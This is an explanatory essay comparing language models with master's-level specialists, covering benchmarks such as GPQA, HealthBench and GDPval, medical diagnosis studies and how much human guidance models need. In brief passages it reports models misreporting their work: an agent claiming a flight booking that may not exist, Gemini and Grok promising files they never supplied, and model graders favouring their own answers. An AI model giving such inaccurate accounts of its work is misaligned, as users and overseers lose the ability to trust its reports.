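# Language models compared with master's-level specialists, and the human guidance they still need

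## Skill level and need for guidance as separate questions

Since 2025, some companies that build large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests, have likened them to people with doctorates. These comparisons usually concern the quality of the work and leave out how much a person has to help by choosing the task, supplying the background, correcting the course and deciding whether the result is fit to use. A model could write as well as a trained specialist and still need far more or far less of this help than the specialist does.

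A master's-level specialist is a convenient benchmark for both skill and need for guidance. An employer expects such a person to handle a field's standard work and to ask for direction when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude are examples. On its own, a model takes in text (and often images) and returns text. It cannot open a spreadsheet or send an email unless somebody connects it to software that can.

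An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. It acts in steps, and the result of each step feeds into the next. The word has no settled meaning, however. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and quote two current definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on the model's control over its own process and tools. OpenAI's definition therefore requires independence from the user, whereas Anthropic's could still cover a model that stops for approval every few minutes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, require only that the software contain a model and take actions in some environment. Their definition suits a study of guidance best because it does not assume how much guidance an agent needs.

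The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and rules for continuing. Anthropic describes it as the system that processes inputs, organises tool calls and returns results, and uses "scaffold" as a synonym. An evaluation harness is a separate testing system that assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the output. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) in response to engineers' confusion over these terms.

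The harness affects the result considerably, so a test score measures the model and harness together. In one experiment, Anthropic had one agent break a product specification into a list of tasks and another build the features one at a time, leaving files so that the next session could continue the work. A team leader would otherwise do much of this, so a harness can provide part of the guidance.

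### What a master's-level specialist does

A master's-level specialist applies knowledge and standard methods to produce finished work that a client or employer could use, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. A junior economist at a competition authority can estimate how a merger would affect prices and write up the answer. Someone more senior decides which mergers are worth analysing and how cautious the conclusion must be.

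The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which publishes reference standards for British degrees, describes what bachelor's, master's and doctoral graduates should be able to do in *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024). A bachelor's graduate with honours has coherent knowledge of the field's key parts and uses established techniques accurately. A master's graduate, usually after at least one further year, must also apply knowledge with originality and be able to criticise methods as well as use them. A doctoral candidate, normally over three years of full-time study, must create new knowledge through research good enough to satisfy peer review, and be able to adjust a project's design when unforeseen problems arise.

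Given data on hospital waiting times, a bachelor's graduate can run the analysis that the textbook recommends. A master's-level specialist should notice that the data violate one of its assumptions and pick a better method, and a doctoral researcher might devise a new one. A professional with long practice may hold any of these degrees. Practice mostly adds experience of particular cases, such as which records hospitals fill in carelessly, which mistakes are serious, and when a usually sound method gives an absurd answer.

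Degrees are only a proxy for all this. Oxford and Cambridge grant the title of MA to their bachelor's graduates after some years, without further study or assessment. British first degrees in medicine are at master's level but keep the name "Bachelor" for historical reasons. QAA's older guide, *Masters Degrees Characteristics*, says that awards with similar titles vary between universities and disciplines, above a common threshold. Experience can also stand in for study. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, a British professional body, accepts a bachelor's degree for its title of *Chartered Mathematician* if it is followed by training and employment that yield competences equivalent to a taught master's.

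The label "master's-level" is loose, but a bigger problem is that few studies recruit people whose highest qualification is a master's degree. Most compare models with students or trainees, or with PhD holders and experienced professionals, so readers have to estimate where the master's level falls between these groups.

### How skill, reliability and guidance come apart

The European Qualifications Framework (EQF) makes a similar distinction for people. The European Union's Europass service summarises it in *Description of the eight EQF levels*, which defines each level by knowledge, skills, and "responsibility and autonomy". At level 1, a person works under direct supervision. At level 7, which corresponds to a master's degree, a person manages complex and unpredictable work that calls for new strategies. All three rise together across the levels because study and work experience tend to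 build all of them in people. A model may not develop all three together, and a written exam mainly tests knowledge and skills.

Even universities test independence less strictly than knowledge. QAA expects a typical holder of a master's degree to plan and carry out professional tasks autonomously, but does not require students to demonstrate this to receive the degree. A specialist can also meet that description and still take direction, because planning a task is a smaller responsibility than choosing it.

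Skill level is the quality of a model's work on a given kind of task under stated conditions. Reliability is how consistently the model succeeds when it repeats the same task. Guidance is everything a person adds to get acceptable work from the model.

Suppose a company wants to close a warehouse and asks its law firm for advice. A partner at the firm sees that the lease poses no risk but the duty to consult staff does. She asks a model for a memo on that duty, attaches the employment contracts and sets a four-page limit. The model writes an excellent memo. If she had just forwarded the client's email, which mentions only the lease, the model might have written an equally polished memo on the lease, but that memo would not have reduced the client's risk. The model is equally skilled in both cases, and the difference in usefulness comes from the partner's guidance.

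A model can do good work on average and still be unreliable. If a law partner gives it the same request ten times and two of the memos cite a repealed statute, the average quality may still look high. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) object in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that the usual test scores seldom show how much a model's output varies on the same task or how bad its errors are. In such scores, a coding agent that misspells a command and one that deletes a live database each count as one failure.

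An agent can need little guidance without being highly skilled. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator and does sums in the background all day without supervision.

Guidance has three parts, and the memo contains all of them.

- **Context** is the facts, aims and standards particular to the task or the organisation. Here it includes the contracts, the page limit and the partner's knowledge of what the client fears.
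- **Steering** is the corrections and decisions that a person gives while the work is under way. The partner might tell the model halfway through to drop the section on temporary workers.
- **Checking** is the work of deciding whether the result is right and fit for use. She looks up the statutes and decides whether the memo can go out.

People checking a model's work have to look beyond the model's own account of it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

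Models need some guidance for reasons unrelated to skill. A newly hired lawyer, like a model, would have to be given the contracts. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent researching an economic question finds an article behind a paywall, which a better model would also face, and the user decides whether to get access or skip it. A fair comparison therefore weighs the guidance a model needs against the guidance a master's-level specialist would need for the same job.

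Many tests supply part of the guidance a model needs without counting it as help. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The professionals who wrote its tasks had to include the work scenario, the background material and detailed requirements for the output. This is sensible test design, and it makes the tasks more like real work than exam questions are. But a high score then measures the model's skill at solving a problem that someone else has already defined.

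How much guidance people give a model is a poor measure of how much it needs. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability. With the same model, tools and request, the user can be an operator who does the planning, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives feedback, an approver, or an observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise uses one scale for what an agent can do, with rising levels that include "junior" and "senior" operators, and another for the autonomy its owner allows. The capability rating informs the permission but doesn't determine it, so a bank may require a signature for every payment however good the agent is.

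Users also misjudge when an agent needs them. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over. A count of interventions can therefore overstate or understate how much help the agent needed. Better evidence comes from holding the model and harness fixed, adding or removing one kind of help, and comparing the results.

### The "PhD-level" claims

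The comparison with graduates reached a wide public in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". At the launch, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the model to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he also told reporters GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like an expert with a doctorate. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's model, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything". Perrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken to name OpenAI as the only developer to make such a claim. The physicist Matthew Schwartz rated Claude more modestly, as a second-year graduate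 student, which is closer to the master's level.

Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, suggested to the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". She may be right, but the phrases can still be tested, and each needs a different test.

The phrase "talking to" an expert describes an impression. Researchers could test it by putting the same questions to the model and to PhD holders in the field, then having other specialists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. A good result would show that the model answers questions like someone with a doctorate, but not that it can do the original research that QAA's standard requires for one. Testing that would take a whole research project, with a record of the help a supervisor gave.

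"In anything" covers every field, so a high average across subjects cannot establish the claim, and a clear shortfall in one subject refutes it. Musk's version is stronger still, since the model would have to beat PhD holders in every field. "On demand" implies reliability, and testing that requires repeated runs of the same task.

Of these claims, OpenAI's phrase "in everyone's hands" implies the least need for guidance. Read literally, it means that a person with no training in a field can get expert work from the model. To test this, laypeople would have to write their own requests, but most tests use requests that specialists wrote. OpenAI did not go this far in medicine. The same post described ChatGPT as a partner for understanding results and weighing options, not a replacement for a medical professional. OpenAI's later GDPval compares finished deliverables from models and working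 professionals.

### What fixes a human baseline

Each of these tests needs a human baseline, which is the result a stated group of people achieves on the same tasks under stated conditions. A claim that a model beat experts means little unless readers know who the experts were and what they were allowed to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why.

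Who takes part is the most visible choice. A panel of first-year doctoral students and a panel of chemists with twenty years in industry could both appear in a headline as "experts". The choice of summary figure also matters, because a model may beat the average participant and lose to the best one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification when the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

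Time and tools can change the baseline just as much. A lawyer with forty minutes and no database will write a worse memo than the same lawyer with two days and a library. If the lawyer may use a language model, the baseline no longer measures unaided human work. The right conditions depend on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model could replace a specialist needs to compare it with a specialist working under normal conditions, with the usual software and the chance to ask the client what the request means. If a test forbids such questions in order to treat both sides alike, it leaves out part of what a specialist does well.

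Incentives are harder to see. People paid a flat fee may hurry more than people whose reputation is at stake. Perrett and colleagues compared the model with nine entries by teams of PhD-level statisticians in a 2016 data analysis competition. The model received the same detailed instructions and made twenty separate attempts, which showed the spread of its results as well as the average. Competitors usually want to win, but Perrett and colleagues cannot rule out that some teams entered a method to expose its weaknesses. Such an entry would lower the human baseline without reflecting the team's skill.

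## Graduate-level questions and case problems

Written questions are the easiest way to compare models with people, because both get the same text and can be graded against the same answer key. Models now outscore specialists on several such tests. The implications for master's-level specialists depend on who took the test and how much of the work the question writer had already done.

### GPQA and its human baselines

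In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but outsiders could not simply look up, so their paper's title calls the benchmark "Google-proof". Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them. Highly skilled people from outside the field also tried, with free use of web search for half an hour or more. If the outsiders had done as well as the specialists, the questions would have tested searching more than training.

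According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, the specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later. Even after searching, the outsiders answered 34% correctly, about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Rein and colleagues counted both PhD holders and people still working towards a doctorate as specialists, though leaderboards usually describe them all as PhD holders. Some of the doctoral students were probably close to master's level, so the specialists' 65% is nearer to a master's-level baseline than the usual description suggests, although it combines both groups' results.

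When the benchmark came out, the best system built on GPT-4 scored 39%, only a little above the outsiders. OpenAI's later o3 reached 83.4% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for difficulty and quality. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 96.0% on the same subset, missing about eight questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An outside test, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gives the model a similar score of 96.3%.

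Artificial Analysis prints the specialists' 65% next to the Diamond scores, which somewhat overstates the models' advantage. Rein and colleagues measured that figure on a wider set of questions, and they picked the Diamond questions partly because specialists had answered them correctly, so specialists would probably score above 65% on Diamond alone. Still, a perfect score would be only four points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. On closed science questions of this kind, a single model now performs at least as well as the typical specialist in each of the three sciences.

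### Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench Professional

Two newer tests leave models more room to improve, but make it harder to compare them with people. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam from questions that specialists in many fields sent in. They kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. In early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. With tools, GPT-6 Astra now scores 57.2% in OpenAI's table, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

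Unlike GPQA, the exam has no human score to compare those percentages with. It covers so many fields that any specialist would be an outsider in most of them. A chemist with a master's degree might do well on some of the chemistry and fail nearly everything else, so a model's 65% doesn't place it above or below her. The score shows breadth that no single person has, but models still fail many questions that someone can answer.

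*HealthBench Professional* is closer to ordinary work. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. A physician wrote each conversation, and at least three physicians wrote and revised its rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% after an adjustment for answer length, compared with 60.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are percentages of the available marks, not of patients handled correctly.

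The examples in this benchmark were also selected to be difficult for OpenAI's models at the time. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often a clinician would get a poor answer in everyday use. OpenAI's table doesn't include a physicians' score for comparison.

An earlier version, HealthBench, did compare models with doctors. The Decoder reports that in tests from September 2024, answers that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without any human editing. But GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agree with one another. This supports the grading in general, but it doesn't rule out a slight preference for answers written in GPT-4.1's own style.

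### Contamination, faulty questions and saturation

A high benchmark score can overstate a model's skill if the benchmark's questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Rein and colleagues put GPQA behind a password to prevent this, but people can still discuss the questions elsewhere on the web.

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions and see whether the score falls. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen older flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's perfect score on the original test was therefore a poor guide to its performance on new flaws, though contamination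 need not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At one point it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them and assumed 10% to be cautious. A later audit corrected errors in 42%, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

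A faulty test can still show which of two models is better but give the wrong answer on whether either has reached a human level, because that depends on the exact percentage. The error is smaller if people took the same test, since they would have lost marks on the same questions.

GPQA now has the third problem, saturation, which means that top scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", and the testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. The top three models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results, as of September 1, 2026, score between 94.70% and 95.45%, a spread of less than two questions. That spread is smaller than the standard error of around 2 to 3% that Epoch AI gave for its own GPQA scores when comparing them with developers' figures.

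Models have reached the same ceiling on multiple-choice tests in medicine. In TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow at Harvard Medical School, says they are "consistently scoring close to 100%".

Models can still have weaknesses after they saturate a test. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. Top models scored around 40% in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI had no strong human baseline, but its informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Newer models may do better, but the example shows that a system can answer doctoral-level physics questions and fail at a task that requires no degree, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

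### Which doctors the model beat

Medicine offers the best evidence of how much the result depends on which people the model is compared with, because doctors have recognised grades. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) gave the same questions on eye disease to GPT-4 and three groups of doctors. Doctors without a specialism scored 43%, trainees in ophthalmology 59%, GPT-4 69% and specialists 76%. GPT-4 therefore scored 26 points higher than doctors without a specialism and seven points lower than specialists.

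The trainees are a better match for master's-level specialists than the lowest-scoring group, doctors whose British medical degrees alone would put them at master's level but who had not trained in the subject. If the trainees are the benchmark, GPT-4 was already ten points above master's level on these questions and somewhat below experienced practitioners.

Takita and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*, which pooled 83 studies. The models did not differ significantly from non-expert physicians but did significantly worse than experts. Both publications cover old models, mostly from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so neither shows what level of expertise current models match.

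Models do better in later comparisons. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* used the records of 154 real patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China. Fifteen junior emergency doctors named the main diagnosis correctly in 77.5% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 90.0%, and ChatGPT-4o and Grok3 each did so in 86.0%. Two other models did not do significantly better than the doctors on this measure.

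*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compared three versions of ChatGPT, which scored 97% to 99%, with expert physicians, who scored 92%. The researchers nonetheless saw no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis. All the scores were so high that the cases could hardly have distinguished the models from the experts. The difference between the experts' 92% and the junior doctors' 77.5% doesn't measure the value of experience, because the two groups saw different patients.

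The type of question matters as well as the grade of doctor. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, used a sample of 10,000 emergency visits to test language models on whether to admit the patient, order a scan or prescribe antibiotics. On average, GPT-4-turbo was 8% less accurate than a resident physician (a doctor still in specialist training), and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24% less accurate. A model of that generation could outscore eye-surgery trainees on exam questions but still be less accurate than a trainee at deciding what to do next for an emergency patient. Current models would surely narrow that gap, but by how much is unknown.

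None of these studies reports separate results for master's graduates, but GPT-4 outscored ophthalmology trainees, and later models outscore GPT-4 by wide margins on most written tests. Current models therefore very likely outperform master's-level specialists on closed questions in medicine and the natural sciences. The inference is weaker for fields where nobody has run such a comparison.

### OpenAI's o1 models against physicians

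Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other institutions ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. They published the results in *Science* on April 30, 2026, as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Some experiments used published case reports and vignettes, which are short written cases. The one that received news coverage used real emergency-room records.

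The team took the charts of 76 randomly selected emergency patients whom the hospital later admitted, and divided each chart into three stages. The first stage contained the information available at triage, when a nurse first assesses how urgent a case is: age, sex, main complaint, the nurse's note and vital signs. The second added the emergency doctors' notes, test results and scans. The third added the hospital team's admission notes. At each stage, the model and two experienced internal medicine physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses.

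A different physician read each full chart to establish the patient's actual diagnosis. Two other physicians then graded the lists without knowing which came from the model (Fortune, 2026). A list counted as a success if it contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

At triage, o1 succeeded in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). All three improved as more information arrived, and the gap shrank. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the gap was no longer statistically significant by admission.

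The result was more striking for management, which meant deciding the next steps in a patient's care in five vignettes. TechTarget reports that o1-preview scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone, 41.9 higher than physicians who used GPT-4, and 48.4 higher than physicians with their usual resources. A lead that large is unlikely to be luck in the marking. But with only five vignettes, a model that happens to suit them will look better than it would across the range of patients on a ward.

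Most of the human scores outside the emergency-room experiment came from earlier publications. The critic allenlimd counts five of six experiments that compare the model with physicians from older studies, and argues that differences in cases and graders inflate the gap. In one comparison, physicians who could use search engines and standard references scored 44.5%, but Gizmodo notes that they had worked through a larger and perhaps harder set of 302 cases. Reusing old scores is practical, since recruiting hundreds of doctors again would be slow and expensive, but it makes the size of the model's lead less certain than its direction.

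Contamination was a concern because the model might have seen the published cases in training. Brodeur and colleagues compared its results on cases from before and after its training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, takes this as a sign that contamination is unlikely, though not impossible. He is one of several outside specialists in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Another, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, wants to know where the model fails. A good average would hide errors that cluster among elderly patients, for example, or people who speak little English.

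The choice of physicians drew the sharpest criticism. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine who writes as youcanknowthings, points out that the study tested no emergency doctors. It tested internists, who rarely work at triage. The model outperformed them at the two stages where emergency doctors are usually in charge, but they kept up with it at admission, which is part of an internist's usual work. She may be right that emergency doctors would have done better at triage, though nobody has tested that with these cases. Two physicians are also a weak baseline. Their results differed by four patients, and a third physician's could have fallen well outside their range.

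OpenAI first released o1 at the end of 2024, which the study's co-author Thomas Buckley calls "ancient history now in machine learning time" in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. A current model would probably do better on the same 76 charts, but the study doesn't show how it would do with a different kind of chart. Adam Rodman, another co-author, doubted that o1 would have done such an "impressive" job with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

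### From answering like a specialist to working like one

A model that answers questions as well as a specialist may still be unable to do the specialist's job. It is reasonable to infer job ability from test answers for people, since training usually builds both together, but not for a model. A model's score indicates how well it would do the job only if the work resembles the test, and in a test somebody has already chosen the question, stated it completely and found the answer.

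The choice of question is the easiest of these to overlook. Brodeur and colleagues asked which disease the patient had, but Panthagani's main concern at triage is whether the patient has something that could kill them. An emergency doctor faced with chest pain will fill a list of five diagnoses with dangerous possibilities such as a heart attack, even when heartburn is more likely. She could be marked wrong and still have done her job properly. The 67.1% is a good answer to the researchers' question, but Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition, and a hospital that wanted to use the model at triage would need to know that too.

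The evidence on completeness is more mixed. A GPQA question contains every quantity needed to solve it and little else. Real charts are messier, but emergency staff had interviewed the patients, examined them and decided which tests to order. The choice of tests is itself a clue, because a doctor orders a lung scan when she suspects a lung problem. But the model's lead was largest at triage, where the chart held the fewest such clues, so the model clearly did more than repeat the doctors' suspicions.

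The model did not gather the facts, however. In an interview in Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman says that models are good at combining information that a physician has selected and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. He rates them poorly at the rest of the investigation, including examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice and calling other people. Some of this is due to limited access rather than a lack of skill, since a specialist who saw only the chart couldn't examine the patient either, but an employer would still need someone to do the work.

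The last premise, that the answer is known, makes grading possible. In the emergency-room experiment, a physician could look up how each case had ended. The doctor on duty doesn't know the outcome and must decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Test scores also may not reflect harmful advice given with a right answer. Brodeur gives the example of a model that names the correct diagnosis but also suggests unnecessary tests that could hurt the patient. A grader who looks only for the diagnosis would give it full marks.

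Language models are beginning to work on mathematics problems that have no answer key. Epoch AI now collects problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can verify, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing ones. Even so, mathematicians chose these problems and stated them exactly, and a computer can check whether a solution works, while no equivalent check exists for a patient's treatment plan.

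The scores support a narrower claim, that once a doctor has assembled a case and asked for possible diagnoses, a model can offer a second opinion that is often better than a colleague's. Rodman thinks the most obvious use is catching errors early, when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction. Trials of physicians working with a model are needed to show whether doctors then make better decisions. In one earlier management experiment that Xing cites, physicians who had GPT-4 scored 41%, no better than the 42% GPT-4 scored alone.

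## Single pieces of professional work

A sales forecast or a legal memo has no answer key. The writer must choose the facts, do the calculations and present the result so that a client can use it. Researchers call such finished work a deliverable. They can judge a model's deliverable by comparing it with one a professional made for the same request, or by scoring it against a rubric. The two methods have given rather different impressions of the same models.

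### How GDPval compares models with professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduced *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American gross domestic product, hence the name. In each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, using GPT-4o to decide which duties counted as digital. The 44 selected occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers, journalists and real estate brokers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

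People from these occupations wrote the tasks. The writers had at least four years of experience and averaged 14. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request and a deliverable that reflects the writer's real work, and about two-thirds of the tasks include reference files such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings. One retail executive said the tasks matched her regular work, which included revenue forecasts and presentations for senior managers.

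Every task then went through at least three human reviews. In one, someone from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and human graders compared the deliverables for those 220.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes a professional about 7 hours on average, though one of their tables gives an average of 9.5 hours for the 220 open tasks. A few very long tasks raise both averages. Half of the open tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100. The task writers estimated these times, and reviewers corrected obvious errors.

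To grade a task, someone from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables without knowing which is the human's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first round, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. These clues could have influenced graders who liked or disliked machine-written text.

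Graders also often disagreed. Their agreement was 71%, with half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners at random would give 50%. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a deliverable, but an average over 1,980 verdicts is much steadier.

The human baseline is a professional with 14 years in the job, who would probably do better work than someone who has just finished a master's degree. A model that matches the professional probably would too. However, OpenAI did not test graduates, and some of the 44 occupations don't normally require a master's degree.

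### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals on just over half the tasks, which doesn't match the 47.6% figure.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports 70.9% for the model it introduces, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports 83.0%, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, published in April 2026, reports 84.9%.

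| Model | Score | What the score counts | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | Wins | Professionals in the occupation |
| o3 | 35.2% | Wins | Professionals in the occupation |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | Wins | Professionals in the occupation |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Wins and ties | Professionals in the occupation |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Wins and ties | "Expert human judges" |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Wins and ties | OpenAI does not say |
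| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Wins and ties | OpenAI does not say |

The first three scores come from a cost table in which Patwardhan and colleagues count only wins. Counting ties as well would raise these scores, so the later climb was probably a little less steep than it appears. Even with ties counted, GPT-5 could not have scored above 47.6%, because that was Claude Opus 4.1's score and the best result of that round.

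The missing information about graders is a more serious problem. OpenAI also has an automated grader that runs on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between human graders, but it did worse on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. OpenAI may well have used human graders for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If it used the automated grader, some of the rise since GPT-5.2 could reflect the grader's bias.

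Small differences between the leading models mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder questions, scored 82.3%, lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5 by about six of the 220 tasks. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%.

The series stops there for now because OpenAI's benchmark table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had similar scores in July 2026. GDPval-AA uses a different scale, so its results can't extend OpenAI's series.

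### Why 50% is not parity

A win-or-tie rate of 50% looks like the point where the model and the professional are equally good. Ties move that point upwards. Suppose graders call a share *t* of comparisons a tie. If the two sides are equally good, they split the other comparisons evenly, and the model wins (1 − *t*)/2 of the total. Its win-or-tie rate is then:

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2

When a rate combines wins and ties, parity is at 55% if 10% of comparisons are ties and at 65% if 30% are. A rate that counts only wins has the opposite bias, with parity below 50%, at (1 − *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties. Epoch AI shows the wins-only rate by default and offers the combined rate as an option, so a reader who compares its chart with one of OpenAI's launch posts could easily confuse the two rates.

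On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, which is below parity however many of those were ties. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, so it was above parity unless graders called a tie in about 70% of comparisons, which is very unlikely. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as its first model to perform at or above a human expert level. On GDPval, that is correct unless more than about 42% of its comparisons were ties.

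GPT-5.5 lost the other 15.1% of its comparisons, which means that the human deliverable was better on about 33 of the 220 open tasks. An employer who gave all 220 tasks to the model would still have had to find out which results were inferior.

Models probably lose more often on some kinds of work than on others. In the first round, they did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and did steadily worse as the tasks got longer. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions completely. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not supply it.

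GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do, including tasks that depend on conversations with other people, specialised company software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. Graders considered the instructions well specified in 89% of the open tasks, and GPT-5 did worse in a separate test with shorter instructions. The 84.9% figure therefore applies to tasks that someone else has already defined.

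### How file formats affected the results

The first-round results varied considerably with the type of file. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other type except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, where every model had a low win rate.

Presentation explains much of the difference. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude was especially good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. But more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, probably in place of characters missing from the font, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A professional could hardly send a client a file with such errors, even if every number in it was right.

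The team then gave GPT-5 a general checklist with instructions to avoid unusual characters, turn each page into an image, inspect the image and fix any problems. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, serious errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

GPT-5 therefore fell short partly because it did not check its own work, which a written checklist could partly correct. An employer would need to write the checklist only once, since nothing in it was specific to a task. The remaining 64% shows that the model also had trouble producing decent slides even when told to check them.

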